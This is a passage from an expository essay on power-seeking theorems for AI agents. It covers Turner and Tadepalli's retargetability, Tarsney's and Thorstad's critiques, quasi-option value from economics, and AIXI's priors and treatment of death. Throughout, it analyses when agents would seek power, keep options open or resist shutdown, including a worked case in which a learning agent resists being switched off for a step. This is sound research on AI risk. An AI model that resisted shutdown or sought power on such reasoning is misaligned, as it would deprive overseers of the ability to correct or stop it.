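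An agent with uncertain beliefs can hold infinitely many different beliefs, whereas the MDP theorems assume finitely many states. Turner and Tadepalli note that their main theorem does not need a finite environment, but they do not see how to apply it to partially observable MDPs with infinitely many states. A Bayes-adaptive MDP is a partially observable MDP whose dynamics are hidden. If the agent considers only a few hypotheses and acts for a fixed number of steps, the problem is finite, and the more natural objects to count are the lotteries over physical outcomes that the agent believes it faces.

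### An exit that the algorithm cannot find

Turner and Tadepalli's longest example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of deadly traps. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. The player needs a key to leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli ask how often different decision procedures would leave that room if the reward for the final screen varied.

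A perfect planner would usually leave the room. After 1,000 steps it could have reached far more screens outside the room than inside, so most reward functions over screens favour leaving. Simpler reward functions assign a fixed value to each key, sword, torch and amulet the player holds at the end. A player who stays can end up with only the key or with nothing, while one who leaves can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. Among these simpler functions, those that favour leaving therefore outnumber those that favour staying by at least three to one.

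The result is different for the deep Q-network (DQN), a learning algorithm from 2015. Turner and Tadepalli didn't run DQN themselves. They reasoned from published results in which standard DQN scored zero, so it never obtained even the first key. Changing the value of a sword or a key can't affect an algorithm that never picks up either, because it receives the same rewards throughout training. DQN therefore stays in the first room under every one of these reward functions, so changing them can't retarget it to go further.

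They contrast this with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. This algorithm stays in the first room only if the key is worth more than the sword. If the two values are swapped, it leaves to fetch the sword, so it is retargetable. They expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores much better, to be even more retargetable, and they speculate that more capable algorithms are generally more retargetable.

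DQN's behaviour is also a kind of convergence, since it does the same thing for every goal, but it results from ignorance and is the opposite of option-seeking. Ignorance can lead an agent towards or away from options, depending on the environment. The player begins the game with five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the other four lead to death. An agent that chooses by rewards attached to the actions themselves would usually pick one of those four and die, while an agent that knows the consequences and chooses by them would usually climb down. An agent that has no idea where any action leads and picks at random survives one time in five, whatever its goal.

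### What such theorems predict

Tarsney works with lotteries over final outcomes, so his utility functions don't depend on beliefs. One can read the fixed probabilities in his decision trees as the agent's own. On that reading, information is a form of power because, as in Good's proof, free information removes none of the agent's options and may add new lotteries. Suppose the agent in the two-button room can look behind the panel before its only press. It has a single lottery if it doesn't look, but after looking it can get X, Y or any mixture of the two. A randomly chosen utility function is therefore more likely to favour looking than not, and the average gain is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 per step. Some agents would accept a small loss or risk to look.

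Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may predict little, because most real choices open some options and close others. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and gets an equal chance of the other three. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and gets an equal chance of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the others prefers the first position, where its chance of avoiding that outcome is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 rather than 1/3. The uninformed agent's choice between the room and the dead end varied with its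 utilities for much the same reason.

Tarsney's own paper qualifies this in two ways. First, if we assume a specific distribution of utilities, we can calculate how likely each choice is, as with the uniform rewards above. Second, any agent that maximises expected utility values absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, at least as highly as any other position. It values nearly absolute power almost as highly. The theorems may therefore be more informative about an AI system with a real chance of dominating the world than about one among many rivals. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be worrying.

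For a learning agent, absolute power requires both control and knowledge. If X and Y are the only possible outcomes in the two-button room, an agent that knows what each button does has absolute power there, while an uninformed agent faces the same lottery whichever button it presses. The argument from absolute power therefore works best for an agent that already understands its environment or can safely learn about it.

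Thorstad is more sceptical. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he raised five objections to theorems of this kind. One is that they treat AI agents as wise enough to overpower humanity but model their minds with simple reinforcement learning. Another is that they ignore the judgement of the agents' designers. In his 2026 paper, he argues that fears of an AI catastrophe need a much stronger premise than the tendency to avoid shutdown or keep options open that the theorems supply. They need the premise that many intelligent agents would pursue some goal so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

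Thorstad also argues that we learn little about an actual agent by reshuffling its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces someone who prefers robbery, but that does not mean he could easily have been that person. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most reshufflings favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks the same may be true of an AI system that has learned a good deal about morality. As evidence, he reports that the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure. This single conversation shows that the model recognises the right answer, but it is weak evidence about what such a system would do when acting on its own.

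Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that designers try to specify good reward functions, but replied that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. On this view, the counts describe how few such reward functions there are, not the probability that a given system will seek power. This is a reasonable defence of the theorems, but it leaves open how likely designers are to succeed. That depends on how training shapes a system's goals and also on what the system comes to believe, since an agent that does not know which actions lead to shutdown cannot avoid them on purpose.

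The analysis of Montezuma's Revenge also partly answers Thorstad's "Dreamland" objection, that one could make shutdown attractive by replacing it with a large network of harmless states. When rewards depend on items instead of screens, thousands of screens that show the same items count as one. If all of Dreamland's states are alike in every feature that the agent's goals depend on, they also count as one, so enlarging Dreamland doesn't make it more attractive. However, choosing those features requires already knowing something about the agent's goals.

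## When uncertainty makes open options valuable

The uninformed agent in the two-button room had no use for a second outcome because it could press only once. An agent that expects to learn what the buttons do before choosing can make better use of a second outcome. It may have good reason to keep options open that it would close immediately if it already knew its environment. Economists developed the theory of this behaviour in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly to analyse irreversible choices such as clearing a forest or building a factory.

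### Commit or wait

Suppose an agent can make an irreversible commitment that yields a reward of 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Committing now has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. The agent can also wait one step, which subtracts 1 from its reward, and then either commit or decline. Declining yields 0.

If waiting reveals which case holds, the agent will commit only in the good case. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so the agent waits. If waiting reveals nothing, the agent faces the same gamble one step later, still worth 2. Waiting is then worth only 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent commits immediately.

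An agent that knew the truth from the start, as the optimal agents in the power-seeking theorems do, would never wait. In the good case it would commit and get 10 instead of 9, and in the bad case it would decline and get 0 instead of −1. Only an agent that doesn't yet know the truth and expects to learn it would keep the option open.

### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the standard model of this problem. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of wild land. Development is permanent, and its benefits in the second period are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model by comparing two planners who both preserve the land at first. One will learn the true benefits before the second decision and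 the other will not. If D and P are the second-period benefits of developing and preserving, and E is the average over the planner's beliefs, then:

quasi-option value = E( max(D, P) ) − max( E(D), E(P) )

This is again the value of perfect information, but only for a planner who has kept the land undeveloped. Quasi-option value is therefore the extra value a reversible choice has because it lets the planner act on what they learn later. In the commit-or-wait example, it is 5 − 1 = 4. Fisher admits that generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, left this amount out by replacing uncertain future benefits with their expected values.

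The "quasi" distinguishes the idea from an older notion of option value, which Burton Weisbrod proposed in 1964. According to Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* (1993), the older notion depends on risk aversion. Quasi-option value does not require it, since the agent in the example waits even though it cares only about its expected payoff.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the corresponding rule for investors, who should commit only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the information they would gain. In the example, deferring costs 1 and the information is worth 4, so the agent should wait. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes how the value of the information can also be used as a tax on development. An agent that ignored the coming news would still decide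 correctly if it were charged 4 for committing now, because committing would then be worth −2 and waiting 1. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some of the standard conclusions need changing when the agent can choose how much to develop. In particular, the right tax then need not equal the value of the information.

Financial economists use a different measure, which Dixit and Pindyck popularised in 1994. It is the gain from being able to postpone a decision rather than having to take it now or never. In the example this is 5 − 2 = 3. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the two measures generally differ, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. Quasi-option value measures how much learning adds once the decision is delayed. Dixit and Pindyck's measure also subtracts what is lost by delaying, so it is lower by 1 here.

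Claude Henry published a closely related result in 1974, the irreversibility effect. An agent that expects more information before its later choices will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested this in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* by varying how much information human subjects could expect, and the data strongly supported it.

### Conditions for waiting

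Waiting is worthwhile only if there is an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility, according to the OECD's guidance on cost–benefit analysis. The example shows how good that opportunity has to be.

Suppose the news is a forecast that is right with probability q in either case, where q is at least one half. If the agent commits only after a favourable forecast, waiting is worth:

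10 × 0.6q − 10 × 0.4(1 − q) − 1 = 10q − 5

This is more than 2 when q is above 0.7. When q is between 0.6 and 0.7, the forecast has some value, but less than the agent loses by waiting. When q is below 0.6, the forecast has no value to this agent, because even an unfavourable one would leave its confidence in the good case at 50 per cent or more, and it would commit anyway. Graham-Tomasi makes the general point that the prospect of learning does not affect a decision if nothing the agent could learn would show that decision to be wrong.

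The value of waiting also depends on whether the opportunity will still be available. If a rival may take it in the meantime, and it remains available with probability s, then waiting for the full truth is worth 6s − 1. This exceeds 2 only if s is above one half. An agent with competitors may therefore rush into commitments it would otherwise have studied first.

Finally, the agent must be able to learn the truth without committing. If it can learn the truth only by committing, waiting is worth 1 and the agent has no reason to wait.

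### When only the irreversible act is informative

The need to learn can even favour the irreversible choice. Graham-Tomasi credits Miller and Lad with pointing out that how much an agent learns may depend on what it develops. To find out how much oil lies under a wilderness, for example, someone has to develop part of it.

Suppose an agent owns two plots of land with the same unknown geology. Developing a plot pays 10 if there is oil and −10 if there is none, and the probability of oil is 0.4. The expected value of developing one plot is −2, and of developing both at once, −4. But if the agent develops one plot first, and then develops the second only if it finds oil, the expected value is −2 + 0.4 × 10 = 2. The agent therefore develops the first plot, which is irreversible and has a negative expected value on its own, only to learn whether the second is worth developing.

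If a survey could reveal the geology during a one-step delay costing 1, waiting would be worth 0.4 × 20 − 1 = 7, and the agent would leave both plots alone until the results came in. With only one plot and no survey, the agent would never develop the plot. In the earlier trap example, the agent also learned something by trying the untried action, but if the action failed, it had no later choice in which to use what it had learned.

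### Flexibility and the spread of beliefs

In these examples, one choice is completely reversible and the other is completely final. Economists have also defined flexibility for choices that are reversible to different degrees.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose a menu now and will pick one item from it later. A person has a preference for flexibility if they consider every menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. Someone who knows exactly what they will want also meets this condition, but they value a menu only for its best item, so combining two menus gives them nothing better than the better of the two. Kreps allowed the combined menu to be strictly better than either. For example, a diner who is unsure what they will feel like eating may prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to one that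 serves only fish or only steak.

Kreps's theorem adds one condition, that if adding menu B to menu A brings no benefit, adding B to a larger menu that includes A brings none either. With finitely many items, the person then chooses as if they valued menus by this formula:

value of menu A = Σ over s of ( max over x in A of U(x, s) )

Each s is a taste that the person might have later, and U(x, s) combines the value of item x under that taste with the taste's probability. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that choices among menus cannot separate these two components, because doubling a taste's probability has the same effect on those choices as doubling how much the taste matters.

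*Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) defines flexibility by the cost of changing position. One position is more flexible than another if, in every state of the world, the agent can reach a larger set of positions from it on any given budget. Cash is more flexible than a house in this sense because its owner can exchange it for almost anything else at little cost.

Suppose that in the commit-or-wait example, the agent learns the truth after one step whatever it does, and can then cancel a bad commitment for a fee c of less than 10. Committing now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4c, or 6 − 0.4c, compared with 5 for waiting. The agent therefore waits only if the fee is more than 2.5. If the fee is lower, it commits now and cancels if the commitment turns out to be bad.

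Jones and Ostroy related the value of flexibility to how much information the agent expects to receive, which they measured by the spread of its possible future beliefs. In the example, the agent starts with a probability of 0.6 for the good case. If it will receive no news, its belief will stay at 0.6. A forecast that is right 70 per cent of the time will move it to about 0.78 or 0.39, and the full truth will move it to 1 or 0. The average future belief is 0.6 each time, but better news spreads the possibilities further apart. Formally, one source is more informative than another if it gives at least as high an average for every convex function of the agent's posterior. (A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.)

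More informative news favours the agent that has waited. If its belief in the good case is p when it finally chooses, committing is worth 20p − 10 and declining is worth 0, so it can expect the larger of the two. This value is flat until p reaches one half and then rises, which makes it convex, so spreading out the possible values of p can raise its average. For an agent that has already committed, the value is 20p − 10 whatever p is. Because that is a straight line, spreading out the possible values of p leaves its average unchanged.

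### When better information favours less flexibility

When an early choice is an all-or-nothing commitment, the prospect of better information always pushes an agent towards the more flexible option. Epstein (1980) proved this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, by essentially the argument just given. He also showed that it can fail when the early choice is a matter of degree.

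In his model, the agent chooses an amount x, receives news that changes its belief to b, and then makes a second choice. Let J(x, b) be the highest expected utility it can then achieve, and let Jₓ be the slope of J with respect to x, the benefit of a little more x. At the best x, the average of Jₓ over the possible news is zero. If Jₓ is convex in b, more informative news raises that average above zero, so the agent increases x. If Jₓ is concave in b, the average falls and the agent reduces x. If Jₓ is neither, the best x can rise or fall, depending on which sources of news one compares.

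Convexity is therefore sufficient for the irreversibility effect when a larger x means more flexibility. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave farmland for highways but cannot turn highways back into farmland. Here x is the amount of farmland left after the first period. If the planner learns that more highways are needed, it will pave some of the remaining land anyway, so having kept a little extra makes no difference. If it learns that farms are more valuable, it will wish it had kept more. The benefit of extra farmland is either zero or positive depending on the news, which makes it convex in beliefs, so a planner who expects better information paves less in the first period.

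Saving provides the counterexample. A consumer divides their wealth between three periods. Money saved in the first period earns a known return, and money saved in the second earns an uncertain one. The consumer may receive news about the uncertain return before deciding how much to save in the second period. Saving more in the first period is the flexible choice, because it leaves more money to allocate after the news arrives. But Epstein found that the effect of expecting more informative news depends on the consumer's relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines as consumption rises. The prospect of such news increases first-period saving if this number is below 1, makes no difference if it is exactly 1, and reduces saving if it is above 1.

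The table shows one such case. Money saved in the first period keeps its value, and money saved in the second is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter of its value. The consumer does not discount the future.

| Relative risk aversion | Share of wealth saved at first, no news coming | Share saved at first, full news coming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

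Expecting news has two opposing effects on how much a consumer saves. It encourages saving, because the consumer can put the saved money to better use once the news arrives. But it also encourages spending now, because the consumer expects to be better off later. The second effect is larger when risk aversion is above 1. It does not arise with an all-or-nothing commitment, because an agent that has already committed cannot benefit from news, while a consumer who spends more today can still use the news to make better use of the remaining money.

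These differences are small, and *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. The effect holds, for example, if information becomes more valuable as the agent becomes more flexible. The paper also confirms that the effect fails when people are sufficiently unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which in Epstein's model means high risk aversion. This exception matters for predictions about power-seeking because saving is the closest of these examples to accumulating resources, and expecting to learn more gives some agents a reason to accumulate less.

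### Uncertainty about dynamics and uncertainty about goals

Kreps's formula has the same form as POWER. Both take the value of the best available option under each possible set of preferences and then combine these values. If an agent knew that it would receive a randomly drawn reward function after reaching a state, it should value reaching that state at the state's POWER, apart from the normalisation. An agent unsure of its future goals therefore has a direct reason to seek high POWER.

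Each agent in the theorems already knows its reward function, and the averaging represents the ignorance of an observer who does not. In the simplified Pac-Man game, a player who wants the cherry goes right because the cherry is there. The apple increases the number of goals that favour going right, but this player would give up nothing to keep it available. If the player suspected that the cherry was poisonous and expected to find out on the way, the apple would be worth something to them, even though their goal had not changed.

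Agents with different goals can also behave alike when they must learn how their environment works, even if they would act differently once they knew. Take an agent whose goal is the opposite of the one in the commit-or-wait example, so that committing yields −10 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. Committing now is worth −2 and waiting to learn the truth is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, so this agent also waits. If both agents already knew the truth, one would immediately commit and the other would decline.

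To estimate how common this is among goals in general, suppose the payoffs of committing in the two cases are independent and uniform between −10 and 10, while declining still yields 0. An agent that will learn the truth by waiting then waits under about 31 per cent of these goals, and an informed agent waits under none. Under half of the goals, both payoffs have the same sign, so the agent already knows whether it wants to commit. Under some others, too little is at stake to justify the penalty for waiting. As that penalty approaches zero, the share of goals under which the agent waits approaches one half. Ignorance of the dynamics therefore makes agents tend to keep the option open, but only when their choice depends on what they will learn.

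This tendency is also temporary. Once the agent has learned all it can, its quasi-option value is zero and it commits or declines as an informed agent would. The majorities that Turner and colleagues found by counting goals persist, because learning about the environment does not change how many goals favour each choice.

An agent can have one of the two reasons to resist shutdown without the other. Suppose the irreversible commitment in the example is to accept being switched off, and the agent thinks this will probably serve its goal. If shutdown does serve the goal, then the goal is among the minority that favour shutdown under the theorems, and an agent that knew this would accept at once. The learning agent will resist for a step if it expects to learn something relevant while it is still running, and otherwise will accept immediately.

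## AIXI and the influence of its prior

The agents in the earlier examples considered only a few hypotheses, and their choices depended heavily on how likely they initially thought each one was. An obvious remedy is a prior so broad that it always includes the truth and evidence can pick it out. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a Bayes-optimal agent whose hypotheses include every environment that a computer program could simulate. Nobody can build it, because no computer can carry out its calculations, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. If intelligence and a broad prior were enough to make an agent keep its options open, it should be possible to prove that AIXI does so.

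### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. The interaction history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. An environment ν gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the current action. The next percept can depend on anything in the history, so the framework covers environments that are only partly observable or whose rules change over time.

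AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments whose probabilities a program can calculate, or at least approximate ever more closely from below. It weights them by simplicity:

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Here K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν on a chosen universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Ten observations that are each twice as likely under the more complex environment make the two weights equal. Ray Solomonoff proposed this weighting for prediction in 1964. A prior is universal if it gives every environment in the class a positive weight.

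The mixture ξ combines the predictions of all these environments:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ over ν of w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

Predicting the next percept from the mixture, given the history, is the same as applying Bayes' rule, because environments that predicted the earlier percepts well get more weight.

Finally, AIXI plans up to a last step m. It takes the action aₜ that achieves the first maximum in the expectimax formula, so called because it alternates between expectations and maxima:

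max over aₜ Σ over eₜ … max over aₘ Σ over eₘ of (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

AIXI plans backwards, starting by finding the best last action for every history that could precede it. It then averages over the percepts that could come just before that action to find the best action one step earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the present. Discounting rewards extends the calculation to a future with no last step. As in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the plan accounts for future learning, so AIXI values information and open options, but only as much as they increase the reward it expects under its prior.

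### What the proofs in its favour are worth

AIXI is defined to maximize expected reward averaged over all computable environments, using its own weights. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI is optimal in this average sense, and that other policies do better in some individual environments. Shane Legg and Hutter used the same average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI gets the highest score by definition.

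AIXI also learns to predict the value of its own policy, and its estimate converges on the true value as its history grows. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this holds only for the policy AIXI follows. AIXI can remain wrong forever about the value of actions it does not take.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property, including one that always does nothing, so it is no reason to prefer AIXI. A rival that did better than a given policy in some environment would have to respond differently to some history. The class contains an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts like the given policy and 0 forever to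 any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

We learn little more from AIXI's top intelligence score, because the score depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score weights environments using another machine. For some machines, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible.

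Asymptotic optimality would be a more meaningful guarantee. It requires an agent to eventually do as well as possible from its current situation, in every environment in the class. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau (2010) refuted the conjecture in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, and the result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments.

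No deterministic policy can achieve strong asymptotic optimality either. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites an earlier proof that, for any margin below a quarter of the reward scale, every deterministic policy repeatedly falls short of optimal by more than that margin in some environment. Agents that explore more than AIXI can achieve asymptotic optimality, but the extra exploration is dangerous.

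### Why AIXI can stop exploring

According to Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key idea in Orseau's proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two actions.

The first action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its rewards of 1 starting at step i, which is 1/4 for step 0 and 1/12 for step 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are discounted average rewards per step.

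If the agent never explores, it gets 0.5. If it tries the second action once at step 0, keeps it if it works and otherwise returns to the first action for good, the expected value is:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

Early exploration is therefore worthwhile. Now suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action will ever work falls to 1/103. Even if we generously assume that another attempt would succeed whenever the action is ever going to work, that attempt is worth at most:

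(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 = 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent sticks to the first action from then on.

The payoffs match those of the earlier example with a reversible bad case, so an attempt is again worthwhile only if its probability of success is above 1/11. Under this prior, any failure at step 8 or later reduces the probability that the action will ever work to 1/11 or less, so the agent permanently stops exploring. If the second action starts working at step 150, the agent never discovers this and gets only half the available reward from then on.

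Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI naturally stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. As the example shows, an agent can be that certain and wrong. Cohen and colleagues still consider stopping reasonable, because exploration can destroy an agent. An agent that no longer expects to learn anything useful also has no quasi-option value to protect.

### Dogmatic priors

The agent in that example explored for a while, but Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI may never explore and instead follows whatever policy the prior's designer chooses.

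Take any computable policy π and a small number ε. Let ν be an environment that produces the same percepts as the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 for ever once the agent deviates. Then combine the two:

ξ′ = 1/2 × ν + ε/2 × ξ

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the agent gives ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a probability of ε/(1 + ε). The new prior is still universal, because ξ contributes some weight to every computable environment.

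Rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that deviates from π expects a reward of 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. An agent that follows π expects the same reward from ν as from ξ. If this reward is above ε, following π is the only optimal choice. With ε at 0.01, AIXI would follow π even if it expected only 0.02 per step from doing so, because it values every alternative at less than 0.01.

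Experience does not correct this belief. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no percept can change their relative weights. The agent could tell them apart only by deviating from π, which it considers almost certainly disastrous. It abandons π only if its prospects under π become so poor that it has almost nothing to lose.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform worse than chance. If π correctly predicts every third bit of a binary sequence and gets the rest wrong, an AIXI that is dogmatic about π scores 1/3 on average, while random guessing scores 1/2. In this task, a dogmatic prior does not harm an agent that cares only about the next reward, because later punishment cannot deter it. Another exception is ergodic MDPs, where no mistake is permanent and a Bayes-optimal agent that becomes ever more far-sighted is strongly asymptotically optimal.

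Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference" prior for an agent with a finite lifetime. The underlying machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before passing them to the environment. Every pattern of scrambling is equally likely, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does, which makes every policy optimal. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a third bad prior, which stops a computable version of AIXI from acting.

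Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" universal machine, so it is hard to dismiss these priors as contrived. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the ranking he was looking for does not exist. Requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other using only a short extra program would exclude little. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to simulate the original. For the original to simulate the dogmatic machine, the extra program mainly has to describe the original machine, the policy and ε, so it is short if all three are simple. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine should be the standard.

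For pure prediction, the choice of machine matters much less, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. A predictor sees the correct answer after every guess, but an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, so a false belief about an action it avoids can last forever. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine. Genewein and colleagues agree that this choice may matter in practice, and suggest that training an approximate version on as much relevant data as possible might remedy this.

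### Consequences for option-seeking

Suppose an agent is in a small room with a single outcome, next to a hall that offers a choice of a thousand outcomes, with rewards drawn as in the two-button example. An agent that knows the true dynamics enters the hall under 99.9 per cent of reward functions. Now suppose the agent has a dogmatic belief, held with 99 per cent confidence, that leaving the small room leads to a reward of 0 for ever. Leaving is then worth at most 0.01, so the agent stays under at least 99 per cent of reward functions, however many outcomes the hall offers.

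A different dogmatic prior could make the agent hoard options it has no use for. So without some condition on the prior, no theorem can establish that AIXI seeks options, avoids shutdown or accumulates resources. If the hypotheses were restricted to ergodic MDPs, for example, a sufficiently far-sighted agent would eventually act optimally for the true dynamics, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues could describe its behaviour. But an ergodic environment has no terminal states such as shutdown, so this condition cannot support the prediction that the agent avoids shutdown.

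*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) states that AIXI would arguably seek power to get reward, even if this harmed its creators. It cites a 2022 argument by Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, which depends on further assumptions about what an advanced agent comes to believe. This is compatible with the results on dogmatic priors. A prior shaped by ordinary evidence about the world may well lead AIXI to seek power, but this would result from the evidence rather than from the definition of AIXI.

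### Death as missing probability

AIXI's treatment of its own survival depends on a technical feature of its hypotheses. Some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The class therefore includes environments in which the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to less than 1. The missing probability is:

L = 1 − Σ over e of ν(e | history, action)

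In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret L as the probability that the agent dies. An agent that receives no percept takes no further action and gets no further reward. They prove that, for an agent maximising expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a trap in which every reward is 0.

Adding the same constant to every reward normally has no effect on an agent's choices, but here it can, because the value of death stays at 0 while other values change. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 1. The risky one gives 2, but each time the environment has a 50 per cent chance of ending before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. The table compares always taking the safe action, always taking the risky action, and taking an action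 that ends the environment immediately, first with these rewards and then after subtracting 3 from each.

| Policy | Rewards of 1 and 2 | Rewards of −2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe action | 1 | −2 |
| Always take the risky action | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| End the environment at once | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting 3 reverses the order completely. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that already knows the true environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, provided that some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

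In the theorems of Turner and colleagues, reshuffling the rewards sometimes makes shutdown the best state. For AIXI, however, death is worth 0 under every reshuffling, so certain death is never the best choice if all rewards are positive and always the best if all are negative, regardless of how many outcomes survival offers. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a dogmatic prior cannot make AIXI take an action that it expects to be certainly fatal, because that action has a value of 0, which is below any ε. The prior can still make AIXI take an action that is in fact fatal, if AIXI expected a reasonable chance of surviving.

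Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety mechanism, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became able to. They acknowledge that an agent seeking its own destruction would be dangerous in other ways.

AIXI tends to become overconfident about its safety when it has to learn how dangerous its environment is. Suppose an agent starts out thinking its environment is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 per cent risk of death at every step. After surviving ten steps, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 26 per cent, and after fifty steps about 0.5 per cent. Only its death would be evidence of danger, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that, along the sequence of actions AIXI actually takes, its estimate of the risk of death approaches zero even if the true risk does not. An agent that at first made sacrifices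 to protect itself from such a risk would eventually stop making them.

Surviving gives AIXI no evidence that the dangers it has avoided are harmless. If one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it can become certain that it will survive on its present course while still believing that the cliff is deadly.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability has anything to do with death. A program that stops producing output may have failed as a predictor, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. The agent's beliefs are then imprecise and allow every way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. The agent evaluates each policy under the division that is worst for that policy.

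If rewards are never negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards, the worst continuation gives 0 for ever. The value is then the same as on the death reading, so AIXI behaves the same way. In the example with rewards of 1 and 2, however, the worst continuation gives 1 for ever. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 and beats the safe one, which is still worth 1. Subtracting 3 from every reward now lowers every value by 3, so the order stays the same. An agent that reasons this way never prefers a guaranteed end to another course of action, whether its rewards are positive or negative, because it treats the end as the worst possible future.

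Wyeth and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. A third option, which goes back to Solomonoff, is to ignore hypotheses that stop making predictions and rescale the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, this would remove the danger and value the risky policy at 2. How AIXI values the end of its own existence therefore depends on a modelling convention as well as on its prior and its rewards.

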